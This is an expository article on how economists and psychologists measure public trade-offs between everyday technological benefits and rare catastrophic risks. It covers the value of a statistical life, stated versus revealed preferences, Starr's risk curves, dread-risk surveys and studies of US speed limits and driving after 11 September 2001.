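# How the public trades everyday benefits against small risks of technological catastrophe

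## How the value of avoiding a rare disaster is measured

Cars, power stations, chemicals and software bring everyday benefits, but some technologies also carry a small chance of a very large accident. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have studied how the public weighs these benefits and risks since at least the 1960s, largely because governments need to know. A regulator who tightens a safety rule makes something more expensive, slower or unavailable, and has to judge whether the public would think the extra safety worth it. Researchers survey people, run experiments with real money, and study wages, prices and votes. The results often disagree, partly because of the methods themselves.

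### Expected deaths

A low-probability catastrophic risk is a small chance of an event that would kill very many people, or do comparable damage, at once. Suppose a technology has a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that would kill a million people. The expected number of deaths is the chance multiplied by the death toll, which comes to one a year. A technology that kills exactly one person every year has the same expected number.

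The two situations look very different to people living through them. The machine kills 100 people over a century, and everyone can count the deaths. The other technology will almost certainly kill nobody in that time, since the chance of even one accident is about 1 in 10,000. But if an accident happens, it kills a million people at once, including many of the doctors, employers and relatives who would normally help survivors recover from a smaller accident.

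When a rare accident that kills many people at once and a more frequent, smaller one have the same expected deaths, someone who cares only about expected deaths would pay the same to eliminate either. Someone who gives extra weight to deaths that happen all at once, which economists call catastrophe aversion, would pay more to eliminate the rare accident. Calculation cannot establish which attitude is right or which is closer to the public's.

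### What people say and what they do

A stated preference is what people tell a researcher they would choose, pay or accept, while a revealed preference is what their purchases, behaviour or votes imply. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance page *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives smoke detectors and car safety options as examples of revealed preference, because the price buyers pay for them indicates how much they value a lower risk of dying in a fire or a crash.

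Either kind of evidence can yield two different sums. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit or remove a risk, and willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take as compensation for losing the benefit or bearing the risk. The two differ widely in practice, although under textbook theory they should be nearly equal for small stakes. *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) pooled studies that measured both for the same good. On average, WTA was 3.28 times WTP, and for environmental goods it was 6.23 times. The gap was smaller for ordinary private goods than for public ones, and the use of hypothetical questions did not fully explain it. It was also smaller where people had experience of valuing the good, in real markets or in repeated trials. Nobody has experience of buying and selling the chance of a catastrophe,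 so the gap for such risks is probably toward the large end of the range.

Another reason the two sums differ when death is at stake is that a person's wealth limits what they can pay, while nothing limits the compensation they can demand. The choice of question also depends on an assumption about rights. Asking what residents would pay to have a dangerous plant removed assumes that the owner may run it unless they buy him out, while asking what they would accept assumes that they may refuse the plant until he has paid them.

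### The value of a statistical life

To compare a reduction in the risk of death with its cost, analysts convert the reduction into money. They use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the total amount that many people would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one death on average. In an example from EPA, a measure would lower the risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, so expected deaths would fall by one. If people would pay an average of $100 each for this reduction, the VSL is the group's total of $10 million. Dividing one person's payment by that person's risk reduction gives the same result ($100 ÷ 0.00001 = $10 million).

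Most estimates come from wages. The economist Kip Viscusi told Marketplace (2019), an American radio programme on business, that workers earn about $1,000 a year more for taking on a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying on the job. Ten thousand such workers receive $10 million between them, and on average one of them dies. (Strictly this is a WTA, since the workers take money to bear a risk.)

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the term "value of a statistical life" (VSL) in 1968. According to Banzhaf (2014), in *Retrospectives*, Schelling hoped to avoid the moral problem of pricing a life by speaking of risk instead of individual lives, but Banzhaf thinks he made the problem worse. Many people still take the VSL for the worth of a particular person, as Resources' *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life* notes. According to Viscusi and Aldy, analysts value the lower probability of death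 that everyone in the population enjoys beforehand, not the lives that turn out to have been saved. EPA once proposed to quote the figure per "micro-risk", a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A VSL of $10 million then becomes $10 per micro-risk, which sounds much less like the price of a person's life.

Government figures for the value of a statistical life (VSL) vary by agency and year. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with values updated in March 2026, sets the figure at $14.2 million for a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts adjust to the year of the analysis. How much weight the figure gets is a political decision. Feldscher (2026) reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing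 air pollution* that EPA would stop counting the economic value of better health when it sets air pollution limits. Economists have also applied the VSL to AI.

The case for using people's own willingness to pay is strongest when those who gain from a rule also pay its whole cost. Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues that forcing these people to buy protection they don't think is worth the price hardly helps them, unless they lack information or reason badly about the risk. Rules to prevent a catastrophe seldom meet this condition, because the accident would also kill people who never used the product.

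Adding up what people will pay for safety also gives more weight to the fears of the rich, who can pay more than the poor. Shrader-Frechette (2005), in *A Defense of Risk-Cost-Benefit Analysis*, sets out this objection, as well as the objections that market prices are often distorted and that a total conceals who gains and who loses. She still defends the method, arguing that critics rarely offer a better one. She adds that analysts can give more weight to harms that fall on the worst-off, or have rival groups with different ethical assumptions each do their own analysis.

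A more specific weakness of the VSL for rare disasters is that it is based on small changes in each person's own risk and does not extend to large ones. Someone who pays $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk would not pay $5 million to remove a one-in-two risk, because hardly anyone has $5 million. The calculation also gives the same value whether deaths happen one at a time or all at once. At the Department of Transportation's figure, ending the one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is worth $14.2 million a year, the same as stopping the machine that kills one person a year. An analyst who believes that the public is averse to catastrophe has to account for that separately, using other evidence.

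### Why surveys and behaviour both mislead

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what survey respondents say they would pay or do and what they pay or do when the choice is real. It arises because they can promise $100 for safety without having to pay it, and because many people like to appear generous or careful.

Estimates differ on how much people overstate their willingness to pay (WTP) in surveys. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, a systematic review of 50 papers, found that stated WTP averaged 3.2 times actual WTP. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 87 studies, reports a factor of two. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, found a median ratio of 1.35 across 28 studies. The use of a median helps explain the lower figure. Murphy and colleagues also found that a few studies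 had enormous gaps, which raise an average but have little effect on a median. A typical survey may overstate WTP by about a third, and some may overstate it by much more.

The comparisons that suggest dividing survey answers by two or three all use goods that people can actually buy, so researchers can compare what respondents say they would pay with what they do pay. No experimenter can sell a respondent a lower chance of a disaster that kills a million people, so a correction factor for such a risk is a guess by analogy with those goods.

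Many economists trust behaviour more because people have to give something up when they act, but it misleads in other ways. The wage calculation works only if workers know roughly how dangerous the job is and could take a safer one. A man without a smoke detector may have weighed the price against the risk, or he may never have thought about it. A family may live below an old dam because it can't afford the rent anywhere else, in which case we can infer little from its address about how it regards floods. Habit has a similar effect, because people go on doing what they did last year without deciding anything.

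People may wish that a product they use did not exist, even if they are well informed and have alternatives. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* with more than 1,000 American college students. They first measured how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok for four weeks while everyone else kept it, using real payments and a procedure that rewards honest answers. The average was $59, so by the usual reasoning TikTok makes its users better off. Then they asked about a deactivation that would cover all participating students at the same university, including the respondent. Active users were willing to pay an average of $28 to make this happen. By this measure, 64 per cent of them would have been better off without the platform. Many explained that they stayed on it for fear of missing out.

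The $28 figure calls for some caution because the mass deactivation depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university. When the team ran the same experiment with Instagram, respondents thought there was only about a 45 per cent chance of that. But the procedure does not explain the reversal, since navigation apps kept a large positive value when the team asked the same questions about them. Bursztyn and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the version published in 2025.

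### Consumers and voters

The students gave one answer for themselves alone and another for everybody. A consumer's choice differs from a voter's in the same way, because one person's use barely changes a risk that everyone shares, while a voter helps choose a rule that binds everyone.

In a hypothetical town of one million people, every resident uses a product that is worth $200 a year to them. Their combined use creates a 3-in-100,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill the whole town, and each user contributes equally to that risk. If the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million, eliminating the risk is worth $10,000,000 × 0.00003 = $300 a year to each resident. If one resident gives up the product, the risk falls by one millionth of its size, which is worth $0.0003 a year to that resident.

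| Situation | Benefit of the product to one resident | Cost of the shared risk to that resident | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses it | $200 | $300 | −$100 |
| One resident alone gives it up | $0 | $299.9997 | −$299.9997 |
| A rule stops everyone | $0 | $0 | $0 |

As a consumer, the resident compares the first two rows and keeps using the product, but as a voter, the resident compares the first row with the last and supports the ban. Both choices follow from the same preferences, so they are not hypocritical. If the product were worth $400 a year, the same resident would use it and vote to keep it. The result also assumes that the resident is somewhat selfish. One person's use imposes a risk valued at $0.0003 on each of a million people, or $300 in total, so a resident who cared equally about everyone would give up the product even without a ban.

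*Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) presents a model of this kind for eggs. In the model, a shopper pays extra for cage-free eggs only if their distaste for one more carton from caged hens exceeds the difference in price. As a voter, the same person backs a ban if their distaste for all such cartons in the market combined exceeds that difference, a much easier condition to meet. In 2018, 61 per cent of California's voters approved a ban on the sale of eggs from caged hens, while cage-free eggs made up 14 per cent of the eggs eaten in the state.

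The model fits those figures, but there are other explanations. Some shoppers wrongly believe that they already buy cage-free eggs. And a single ballot almost never decides a referendum, so a voter can endorse a ban as a gesture, with hardly more consequence than ticking a box in a survey. A finding about group size is harder to reconcile with the model. If free riding explains the gap between voting and buying, the gap should be wider in large groups, where one person's purchase matters least. But *Why Don't We Vote Like We Shop*, by the agricultural economist Jayson Lusk, reports that his team found a wider gap in small groups. This leaves him with the possibility that people have different, more public-minded preferences when they vote.

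On either account, a purchase is poor evidence of how the buyer would vote, but the accounts differ on what a government should do about this. If people have the same preferences as shoppers and as citizens, the vote corrects a market failure. If the two sets of preferences differ, someone has to decide which one counts.

### Learning from accidents that have not happened

Consumers and voters need some idea of how large the risk is, and for frequent accidents experience provides it. Car crashes happen every day, so drivers hear of them, insurers adjust premiums, engineers compare junctions, and the figures show within a year or two if a safety measure does not work. In *Facts vs. Fears*, the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) gave motor accidents as their example of a hazard with extensive statistics, but added that even there human judgement has to take over at some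 point.

Estimates of the chance of a rare disaster soon have to rely on judgement, because the historical record provides so little evidence. A hundred years without a catastrophe would be 99.99 per cent likely for a technology with a yearly risk of one in a million, and still about 90 per cent likely if the risk were one in a thousand. Such a record is therefore little help in distinguishing the two risks, though expected deaths are a thousand times higher in the second case. It gives good grounds for ruling out only yearly risks above about 3 per cent. Ruling out anything above one in a million in the same way would take some three million years without a catastrophe.

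Trial and error does not work for rare disasters as it does for ladders and lorries, where experience gradually brings wages, prices and habits roughly into line with the danger. Until a disaster happens, a dangerous technology is as uneventful to use as a safe one, and users of either will feel that events have proved them right. The disaster itself may be the first evidence that a technology was dangerous. This limits any attempt to infer the public's tolerance for catastrophe from the past, including the best-known attempt, which the engineer Chauncey Starr made with accident statistics in 1969.

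## Thirty hazards: acceptable risk in statistics and in surveys

Starr, then dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to know how much risk the public accepts from a technology in return for its benefits. His *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* argued that society had already reached acceptable balances of benefit and cost through trial, error and correction, and he looked for those balances in accident statistics rather than by asking people. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) quotes the two assumptions he needed, that national accident records are good enough to reveal consistent patterns and that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to predict what people will accept in future.

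### Starr's curves

Starr calculated the risk of each activity as deaths per hour of exposure. An hourly rate allows flying and skiing to be compared even if people spend different amounts of time on them. He then estimated each activity's annual value per person in dollars. For voluntary activities he used what participants spent, and for involuntary ones, which people can hardly avoid, he used what the activity added to their income. He estimated, for example, that without electricity American output per head would fall by about $1,000 a year, almost a quarter of the total. He then plotted risk against benefit, with separate curves for voluntary and involuntary activities. He also plotted accident rates in mines against miners' wages.

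Starr concluded from these plots that the risk people accept rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so they will tolerate about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He also concluded that the public accepts about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein give skiing as an example of a voluntary risk and food preservatives as an example of an involuntary one. Finally, Starr suggested that people use the death rate from disease as a yardstick for other risks, since the risk of car travel had settled just below that rate by the time nearly everyone travelled by car.

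Otway and Cohen repeated the calculations with Starr's own data and could not reproduce his cube relationship. For miners, Starr had treated the whole wage as payment for danger, although workers in safe jobs also earn a wage. Otway and Cohen put basic pay in coal mining at about $2 an hour in 1967. When they subtracted it, risk rose almost linearly with the remaining pay. Larger coal mines also paid more than small ones and had fewer accidents, so something other than danger was affecting wages. For the other activities, they used a computer to find the best-fitting power.

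| Data | Risk rises with the benefit to the power of | If the benefit doubles, accepted risk rises |
|---|---|---|
| Starr's rule | 3 | 8 times |
| Miners' pay above the basic wage | about 1 | 2 times |
| Voluntary activities | 1.8 | 3.5 times |
| Involuntary activities | about 6 | 64 times |

The figure for involuntary activities comes from only three points: cars, commercial aviation and electric power. Starr had a fourth, natural hazards, but had no benefit figure for it and placed it arbitrarily. The two fitted curves cross, so the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk depends on where along them one measures it, and little evidence supports the factor of 1,000.

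The benefit figures are just as fragile. Otway and Cohen valued electricity by the output of the utilities that sell it and got about $100 a head instead of $1,000. They did not claim their number was better. But under Starr's cube rule, a tenfold change in the benefit changes the acceptable risk a thousandfold, as large as the gap he reported between voluntary and involuntary activities.

Even with better data, we would not know whether people chose the risks in the records. Accident statistics measure how dangerous an activity was, but people decide based on how dangerous they think it is, which the statistics don't record. People also take up a technology for prestige or pleasure and hardly think about the risk of dying. Americans travelled more by car as cars became safer, but their incomes also rose about fourfold over the period that Otway and Cohen examined, so many may simply have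 become able to afford a car. Starr's assumption is weakest for rare disasters, where trial and error does not work.

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg had attacked the method in the Washington Post in January 1970, within months of its publication. Starr had counted four deaths a year for each large conventional power station and used that as the benchmark for a nuclear one. Lederberg wrote that this benchmark would allow a reactor to have an accident causing ten fatal cancers per million people every two and a half years, and that the owner's need to protect the investment would set a stricter limit than public safety. He thought this was the wrong question, partly because the two risks belong to different markets. He could pay for safe wiring at home and teach his family to be careful, and the cost of doing so showed what safety was worth to him. He could not buy personal safety from a reactor,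 and he was not sure where he could emigrate to escape one.

In a letter from UCLA in January 1970, Starr replied that he had tried only to describe a historical balance and had not advocated nuclear power or any standard of value. He thought the point about wiring was irrelevant, since people use electricity at home whatever kind of station produces it, but he agreed that it illustrated the difference between voluntary and involuntary exposure. This is a fair defence of his intentions, but past death rates show what the public is "willing to accept", as Starr put it, only if the public had some say in them.

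### Asking people directly

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues, including Slovic and Lichtenstein, published a survey that asked people Starr's question. Their 76 respondents came from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and included members' husbands. The group was small, politically engaged and fairly liberal, so its answers do not represent those of Americans in general.

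Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the procedure and describe it in *What makes risk acceptable*. Respondents considered 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. Some judged only each item's benefit to society, and the others judged only the risk of dying. They ranked the items, gave the lowest a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item with a risk score of 20 was judged twice as risky as the least risky one. The instructions called this a "difficult, if not impossible, task" and compared it to voting on laws about nuclear power, handguns or road safety.

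Everyone then said whether each item was too risky, acceptable as it was, or safer than it needed to be, and by what factor its risk should change. The instructions defined a risk as acceptable when more safety would not justify restricting or altering the activity. Dividing the perceived risk by the desired factor gives the acceptable risk. If people score an activity at 50 and want it to be five times safer, its acceptable risk is 10.

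Perceived risk and perceived benefit were only weakly related. Respondents saw some very useful technologies as safe and some nearly useless ones as deadly. Half of their judgements were that an item should be safer, 40 per cent that its risk was acceptable, and 10 per cent that it could be riskier. Slovic and colleagues take such answers as evidence that people are dissatisfied with the balance that markets and regulators have struck, which contradicts Starr's premise. Hypothetical bias weakens this evidence, since what people say in a survey can differ from what they would choose in practice.

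After the adjustment to acceptable levels, a pattern like Starr's appeared, in which people would tolerate more risk from more beneficial activities. The correlation was 0.42 among those who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none. This is far from a cube law, since even the larger correlation leaves more than four-fifths of the variation in acceptable risk unexplained.

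### Dread and unfamiliarity

To find out what else mattered, Fischhoff and colleagues had respondents rate every item on nine seven-point scales. These covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, whether skill or care can avert it, how new it is, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, whether people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

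Many of these ratings are correlated. Respondents who see a risk as voluntary also tend to see it as controllable and well understood. Factor analysis uses these correlations to replace many scales with a few composite ones, called factors. A scale's correlation with a factor is called its loading, and researchers name each factor after the scales with the highest loadings. In 1978 two factors captured 80 per cent of the variation in the average ratings. Researchers now usually call them unknown risk and dread risk. Unknown risks are new, delayed in their effects and poorly understood, while dreaded ones are catastrophic, fatal and hard to control.

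The factor names make the original result look neater than it was. In 1978, ratings of dread loaded slightly more on the unknown factor (0.67) than on the second factor (0.60), which consisted mainly of the likelihood of death. The now familiar dread factor, which includes lack of control, emerged in later surveys with more hazards. Slovic and colleagues report that a hazard's score on the dread factor best predicted public attitudes in this research. The higher the score, the riskier people thought the hazard was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

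In 1978, nuclear power had extreme scores on both factors. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, an article about a later survey of some 90 hazards, reports that respondents overwhelmingly saw nuclear power as involuntary, uncontrollable, unknown, unfairly distributed and potentially catastrophic. Cars raised few of these concerns, although they kill far more people each year.

### The same survey 35 years later

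Fox-Glassman and Weber put the same questions to 83 Americans in August 2013, through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the answers of the 75 who appeared to have read the instructions. The items ranked in nearly the same order as in 1978, with rank correlations of 0.91 for benefits and 0.83 for risks. Respondents gave handguns the highest risk score, 77, followed by nuclear power at 64, while cars scored 50. They rated cars and nuclear power about equally beneficial, at 60 and 58. The two technologies still sit far apart on the map because respondents rated them differently on the nine scales.

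| Scale, from 1 to 7 (7 = fully as described) | Motor vehicles | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Delayed in its effects | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Unknown to the people exposed | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Unknown to science | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Controllable | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Old and familiar | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Kills many people at once | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| Evokes dread | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| Likely to be fatal | 4.7 | 5.7 |

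Nuclear power had become much more familiar since 1978, falling from the extreme of the unknown factor to tenth among the 30 items, but people still saw it as catastrophic and dreadful. If this comparison holds, decades of use can make a technology familiar without making it much less frightening. Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that both samples were too small to test such shifts statistically, and that the two groups of people were quite different.

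People rated hazards with higher dread scores as riskier but those with higher scores on the unknown factor as less risky, contrary to the common belief that people fear whatever they do not understand. This is probably because the hazards on the list that people knew least about, such as food colouring, were also the ones they thought least likely to kill, and the unknown factor includes that difference. The survey therefore provides little evidence about how people would react to a hazard that is both poorly understood and deadly. When the separate scales were analysed together, however, newness was associated with higher perceived risk.

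The link between benefit and acceptable risk disappeared in 2013, when the correlations were slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Respondents were also more content, calling 66 per cent of risks acceptable and 26 per cent too high. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that many of the activities had become safer.

The failure to replicate may not mean much, though, because the answers about how much safer things should be are so odd. Those who had rated risks wanted cars to be 7.9 times safer, nuclear power 2.5 times safer and skiing 12 times safer, but thought handguns, which they considered the most dangerous item, needed hardly any change. Small groups of people typing in any multiple they like will produce erratic averages, and the calculation of acceptable risk depends entirely on those multiples.

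### How much the factors explain

The two factors explained 60 per cent of the differences in average perceived risk between the 30 items in 2013, but only 21 per cent of the differences in acceptable risk. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, the theory's most persistent critic, argued that even the 60 per cent figure overstates the theory's success, because averaging a group's answers before the analysis removes most of the disagreement between its members. When he looked at individuals, he found that the usual factors explained only about a fifth of the variation in perceived risk. He also argued that the standard scales left out things that matter to people, such as whether a technology seems to tamper with nature.

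Fox-Glassman and Weber accept that group averages probably exaggerate how consistent individuals are. The two findings are compatible because dread helps predict that the public as a whole will worry more about reactors than about lawnmowers, but does not predict well which of two neighbours will worry more about the reactor. The group average may be good enough to forecast a referendum, although a close result depends on the individual differences that averaging removes.

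The map also depends on the questions asked. Slovic and colleagues describe work by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, who asked people how similar pairs of hazards were instead of giving them a list of qualities to rate. People judged homicide to be similar to war and terrorism, though its ratings on the usual scales were very different. Johnson and Tversky suspected that much of the dispute over reactors stemmed from the resemblance between nuclear power and nuclear weapons, an influence that would be hard to detect with nine scales about accidents.

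### Why benefits and risks seem to move in opposite directions

The weak relationship between risk and benefit in 1978 was between group averages. Within individuals, the relationship is often clearer and negative. Slovic and colleagues review research in which one type of respondent saw beneficial activities as safe and less beneficial ones as dangerous, although another type recognised that some activities were both risky and highly beneficial. If anything, one would expect actual risk and benefit to rise together, since people have little reason to keep a technology that is dangerous and useless.

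Slovic and several collaborators explain the negative correlation by affect, meaning a quick feeling that something is good or bad. They argue that people who like a technology rate its benefits high and its risks low, and people who dislike it do the reverse, without assessing the two separately. Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested this in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). In one experiment they hurried some participants, which should make them rely more on feeling, and the negative correlation became stronger. In another they gave people information about only the risk or only the benefit of a technology such as nuclear power. People who read only that its benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of its risk.

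A reader might do that for a sensible reason, for instance by assuming that engineers take more care over an important technology. But that would not easily explain why the pattern is stronger when people are rushed. If feeling drives both ratings, many people do not experience a useful but dangerous technology as a trade. In that case, they never weigh $200 of benefit against $300 of risk, as in the economist's calculation, and news about a technology's benefits can change their view of its safety.

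### Whether the public misjudges risk

In *Risk Within Reason*, the economists Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990) argue from evidence of this kind that society overreacts to unlikely but conspicuous dangers, such as traces of carcinogens, and does too little about driving and diet. People overestimate rare causes of death such as tornadoes and underestimate common ones such as heart disease. They find it hard to tell a risk of one in 10 million from one of one in 100,000, although the second is 100 times larger. Regulators follow the public and treat new technologies more strictly than old ones. Zeckhauser and Viscusi believe this makes products more expensive and puts people in greater danger.

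One of their examples is a forced game of Russian roulette in which the player may pay to remove one bullet from a six-chamber revolver. The revolver holds three bullets in the first version and one in the second, so either payment lowers the chance of death by one in six. A player with no heirs should pay at least as much in the first version, because money is worth nothing to him if one of the remaining bullets kills him. In experiments, people usually offer more in the second, where the payment makes them completely safe. The same preference for certainty could lead voters to spend heavily on eliminating a small risk when the money would save more lives elsewhere.

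Sunstein is also wary of public fear. He argues that when a possible outcome is vivid and terrible, people focus on how bad it would be and neglect how unlikely it is. He wants regulators to rely on scientific estimates and cost-benefit analysis, partly as a check on this tendency.

Slovic and colleagues reply that experts and the public often mean different things by "risk". Experts' ratings closely follow the number of deaths in an average year. Lay people's ratings also reflect whether a hazard could cause a catastrophe or threaten future generations, so they can differ even from lay people's own estimates of yearly deaths. Aversion to catastrophe is therefore not an error in counting deaths, whether or not it is justified.

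Nuclear power provides the best evidence for this reply. *Lesson 2 Background Notes*, a set of teaching materials, lists technical estimates of yearly deaths next to estimates by League members and students. For nuclear power, the technical estimate was 100, while League members said 20 and students said 27. People who ranked nuclear power among the greatest risks therefore gave a lower figure for deaths in a normal year than the experts did, and correcting it would hardly have reassured them. The same table also supports Zeckhauser and Viscusi, since League members underestimated deaths from handguns (3,000, against a technical estimate of 17,000) and overestimated deaths from vaccinations (65, against 10).

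Both sides are right about different parts of the public's judgement. Better information could correct a sixfold underestimate of gun deaths, but it would not answer Lederberg's objection to a danger that he could neither reduce nor escape. The affect experiments complicate Slovic's defence, because they suggest that some apparent concern for fairness or catastrophe may be dislike of a technology. Rating surveys cannot easily separate such dislike from real concern.

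The experts' advantage also shrinks for rare disasters because, as Zeckhauser and Viscusi acknowledge, experience reveals little about them. A regulator who overrules the public about such a hazard is relying on a model, so people who distrust the model are not ignoring a known death rate. Zeckhauser and Viscusi also accept that people are better off knowing that an agency will not take chances with their health, whatever the effect on the number of deaths.

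The charge that people misjudge risk is much stronger for cars. Crashes killed about one American in 5,000 each year when Zeckhauser and Viscusi wrote, and the statistics were publicly available. They thought drivers might drink less and wear seat belts more often if they had a more realistic idea of how far they could control the danger. The sense of control that makes driving feel safer than living near a reactor is partly mistaken, since a careful driver can still die in a crash someone else causes.

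## Road travel: time saved against lives lost

Driving is a familiar risk with a steady death toll. *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) reports that the United States had about 2,500 fatal crashes each February and 3,500 each August from 1996 to 2000, and that no month departed from its average by more than 3 or 4 per cent. That regularity makes roads a useful benchmark for how people trade small gains in time against deaths.

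### The 65 mph limit

In 1974 Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 mph to save fuel. In 1987 it let states raise the limit to 65 mph, only on rural interstates (long-distance motorways outside cities), and forty states did. In *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004) treat this as an offer of shorter travel times in exchange for more road deaths. From a state's acceptance, they infer an upper limit on the value it placed on a life.

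When they compared fast roads with slow ones, they found almost no relation between speed and deaths, probably because drivers slow down where a road is dangerous. So they isolated the change in speed that came with the new limit. In the 21 states that adopted it and had usable speed records, they compared rural interstates with urban interstates and other main rural roads, where the limit had to stay at 55 mph. They also compared those rural interstates with roads in seven states that kept 55 mph everywhere.

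The published version of their main paper, *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, estimates that average speed rose by about 4 per cent, or 2.5 mph, and the death rate by roughly 35 per cent. Speeds rose by much less than the 10 mph increase in the limit, presumably because many drivers had been ignoring the old one. Across the two main estimates, a 10 per cent rise in deaths went with a fall of about 1.06 per cent in travel time. The value of a life can be calculated from this result in three steps.

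| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of driving per death before the change | 6.122 billion hours ÷ 5,187 deaths | 1.18 million hours |
| Hours saved per extra death | 1.18 million × 0.106 | about 125,000 hours |
| Value at the average wage (1997 dollars) | 125,000 × $12.33 | about $1.54 million |

For a single driver, the benefit and the risk were both tiny. Driving 100 miles at 62.5 mph instead of 60 saved four minutes, worth about 82 cents, and raised the chance that the trip would end in a death by about one in two million.

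The $1.54 million is an upper limit, because a state that valued a life at any lower amount, such as $500,000, should also have accepted the offer. Only a state with a higher value, such as $5 million, should have turned it down. In the 2002 working paper, Ashenfelter and Greenstone put the sampling error at around a third of the figure. Estimates for single states are far less precise, ranging from minus $1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin. Only three of the 21 were statistically significant, and those three averaged $2.31 million, against $1.14 million for all 21. Ashenfelter and Greenstone suspect that journals' preference for significant results inflates other published estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) in the same way.

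### Costs that drivers leave out

In *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?*, van Benthem (2015) re-examined the 1987 change, along with a further round of increases in 1996, using more detailed records from California, Oregon and Washington. A limit 10 mph higher raised speeds by 3 to 4 mph and fatal accidents by 34 to 60 per cent. It also raised carbon monoxide levels near the roads by 14 to 24 per cent, and the rate of late fetal deaths nearby rose by about 9 per cent.

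Van Benthem then calculated how low the value of a life would have to be for the benefits of the higher speed limit to equal its costs. The answer depends on which costs one counts.

| Costs counted | Highest value of a life at which going faster pays (2006 dollars) |
|---|---|
| The driver's own costs only | $6.0 million |
| All deaths in crashes | $5.1 million |
| The above, plus injuries and damage | $3.7 million |
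| The above, plus fuel and climate damage | $2.8 million |
| The above, plus harm to fetuses and infants | $2.0 million |
| The above, plus harm to adults' health | $0.9 million |

EPA's figure in the same dollars is $7.4 million, so the higher limits failed the test by a wide margin. Van Benthem estimates that their social costs were two to seven times their benefits and that the best limit was slightly below 55 mph. The driver's own ceiling is much closer to EPA's figure, and many drivers who cared somewhat less than average about the risk, or somewhat more about their time, would have gained by driving faster.

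Few pollution monitors stood near the affected roads, and van Benthem calls the estimates for adult health highly uncertain. The assumed value of time matters even more. If people value an hour of personal travel at 60 per cent of the wage, as US Department of Transportation guidelines assume, the driver's own ceiling drops from $6.0 million to $2.4 million, and society's ceiling drops to almost nothing, even when adult health effects are left out. The uncertainty therefore hardly helps the case for higher limits, since the main correction weakens it. Cleaner engines would strengthen that case today, at least for a move from 55 to 65 mph.

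Van Benthem converts the earlier ceiling of $1.54 million to 2006 dollars and counts passengers' time as well as drivers', which raises it to $3.28 million. That is still less than half of EPA's figure, which is based largely on wages. Either Americans demand much less money to accept a risk on the road than one at work, or the states' decisions are a poor guide to what Americans wanted.

There are good reasons to suspect the second. Ashenfelter and Greenstone assume that lawmakers knew how many deaths the higher limit would cause and that they chose as a typical driver would have. As evidence that lawmakers knew, they cite a widely circulated 1984 National Research Council report on the effects of the 55 mph limit. As evidence that the choice matched what drivers wanted, they note that no state later went back to 55 mph. But legislatures can leave a law alone for many reasons, and these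 had only two options. Van Benthem found that official documents rarely mentioned injuries, pollution or health. The benefits and harms also fell on different people, because city drivers saved time on rural roads without breathing the air beside them.

In the California egg vote, people supported as voters a restriction they did not observe as shoppers. The speed limit reverses that pattern if lawmakers simply gave drivers what each wanted for himself. Laws can reflect consumers' private preferences instead of correcting for the harm consumers do to one another.

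### Driving after September 11

The attacks of 11 September 2001 changed how people saw flying, which had been much safer than driving. Gigerenzer cites an estimate that flying nonstop from Boston to Los Angeles was about as dangerous as driving 12 miles. Domestic air travel was 20 per cent lower that October than a year before, and still 12 per cent lower in December. Gigerenzer reasoned that if fear of another attack led some people to drive instead, some of them must have died on the road as a result.

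He took the average number of fatal crashes in each calendar month from 1996 to 2000 as his baseline, and added nine a month because crashes in 2001 had been slightly above that average before the attacks. The twelve months after the attacks had 1,505 more fatal crashes than this baseline. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that makes 1,595 extra deaths, about six times the 256 passengers and crew who died on the four planes. Traffic on rural interstates, where one would expect people to drive instead of flying, had grown by 1 per cent in the months before the attacks and grew by 5.2 per cent in the three months after. Both traffic and crashes returned to normal after about a year.

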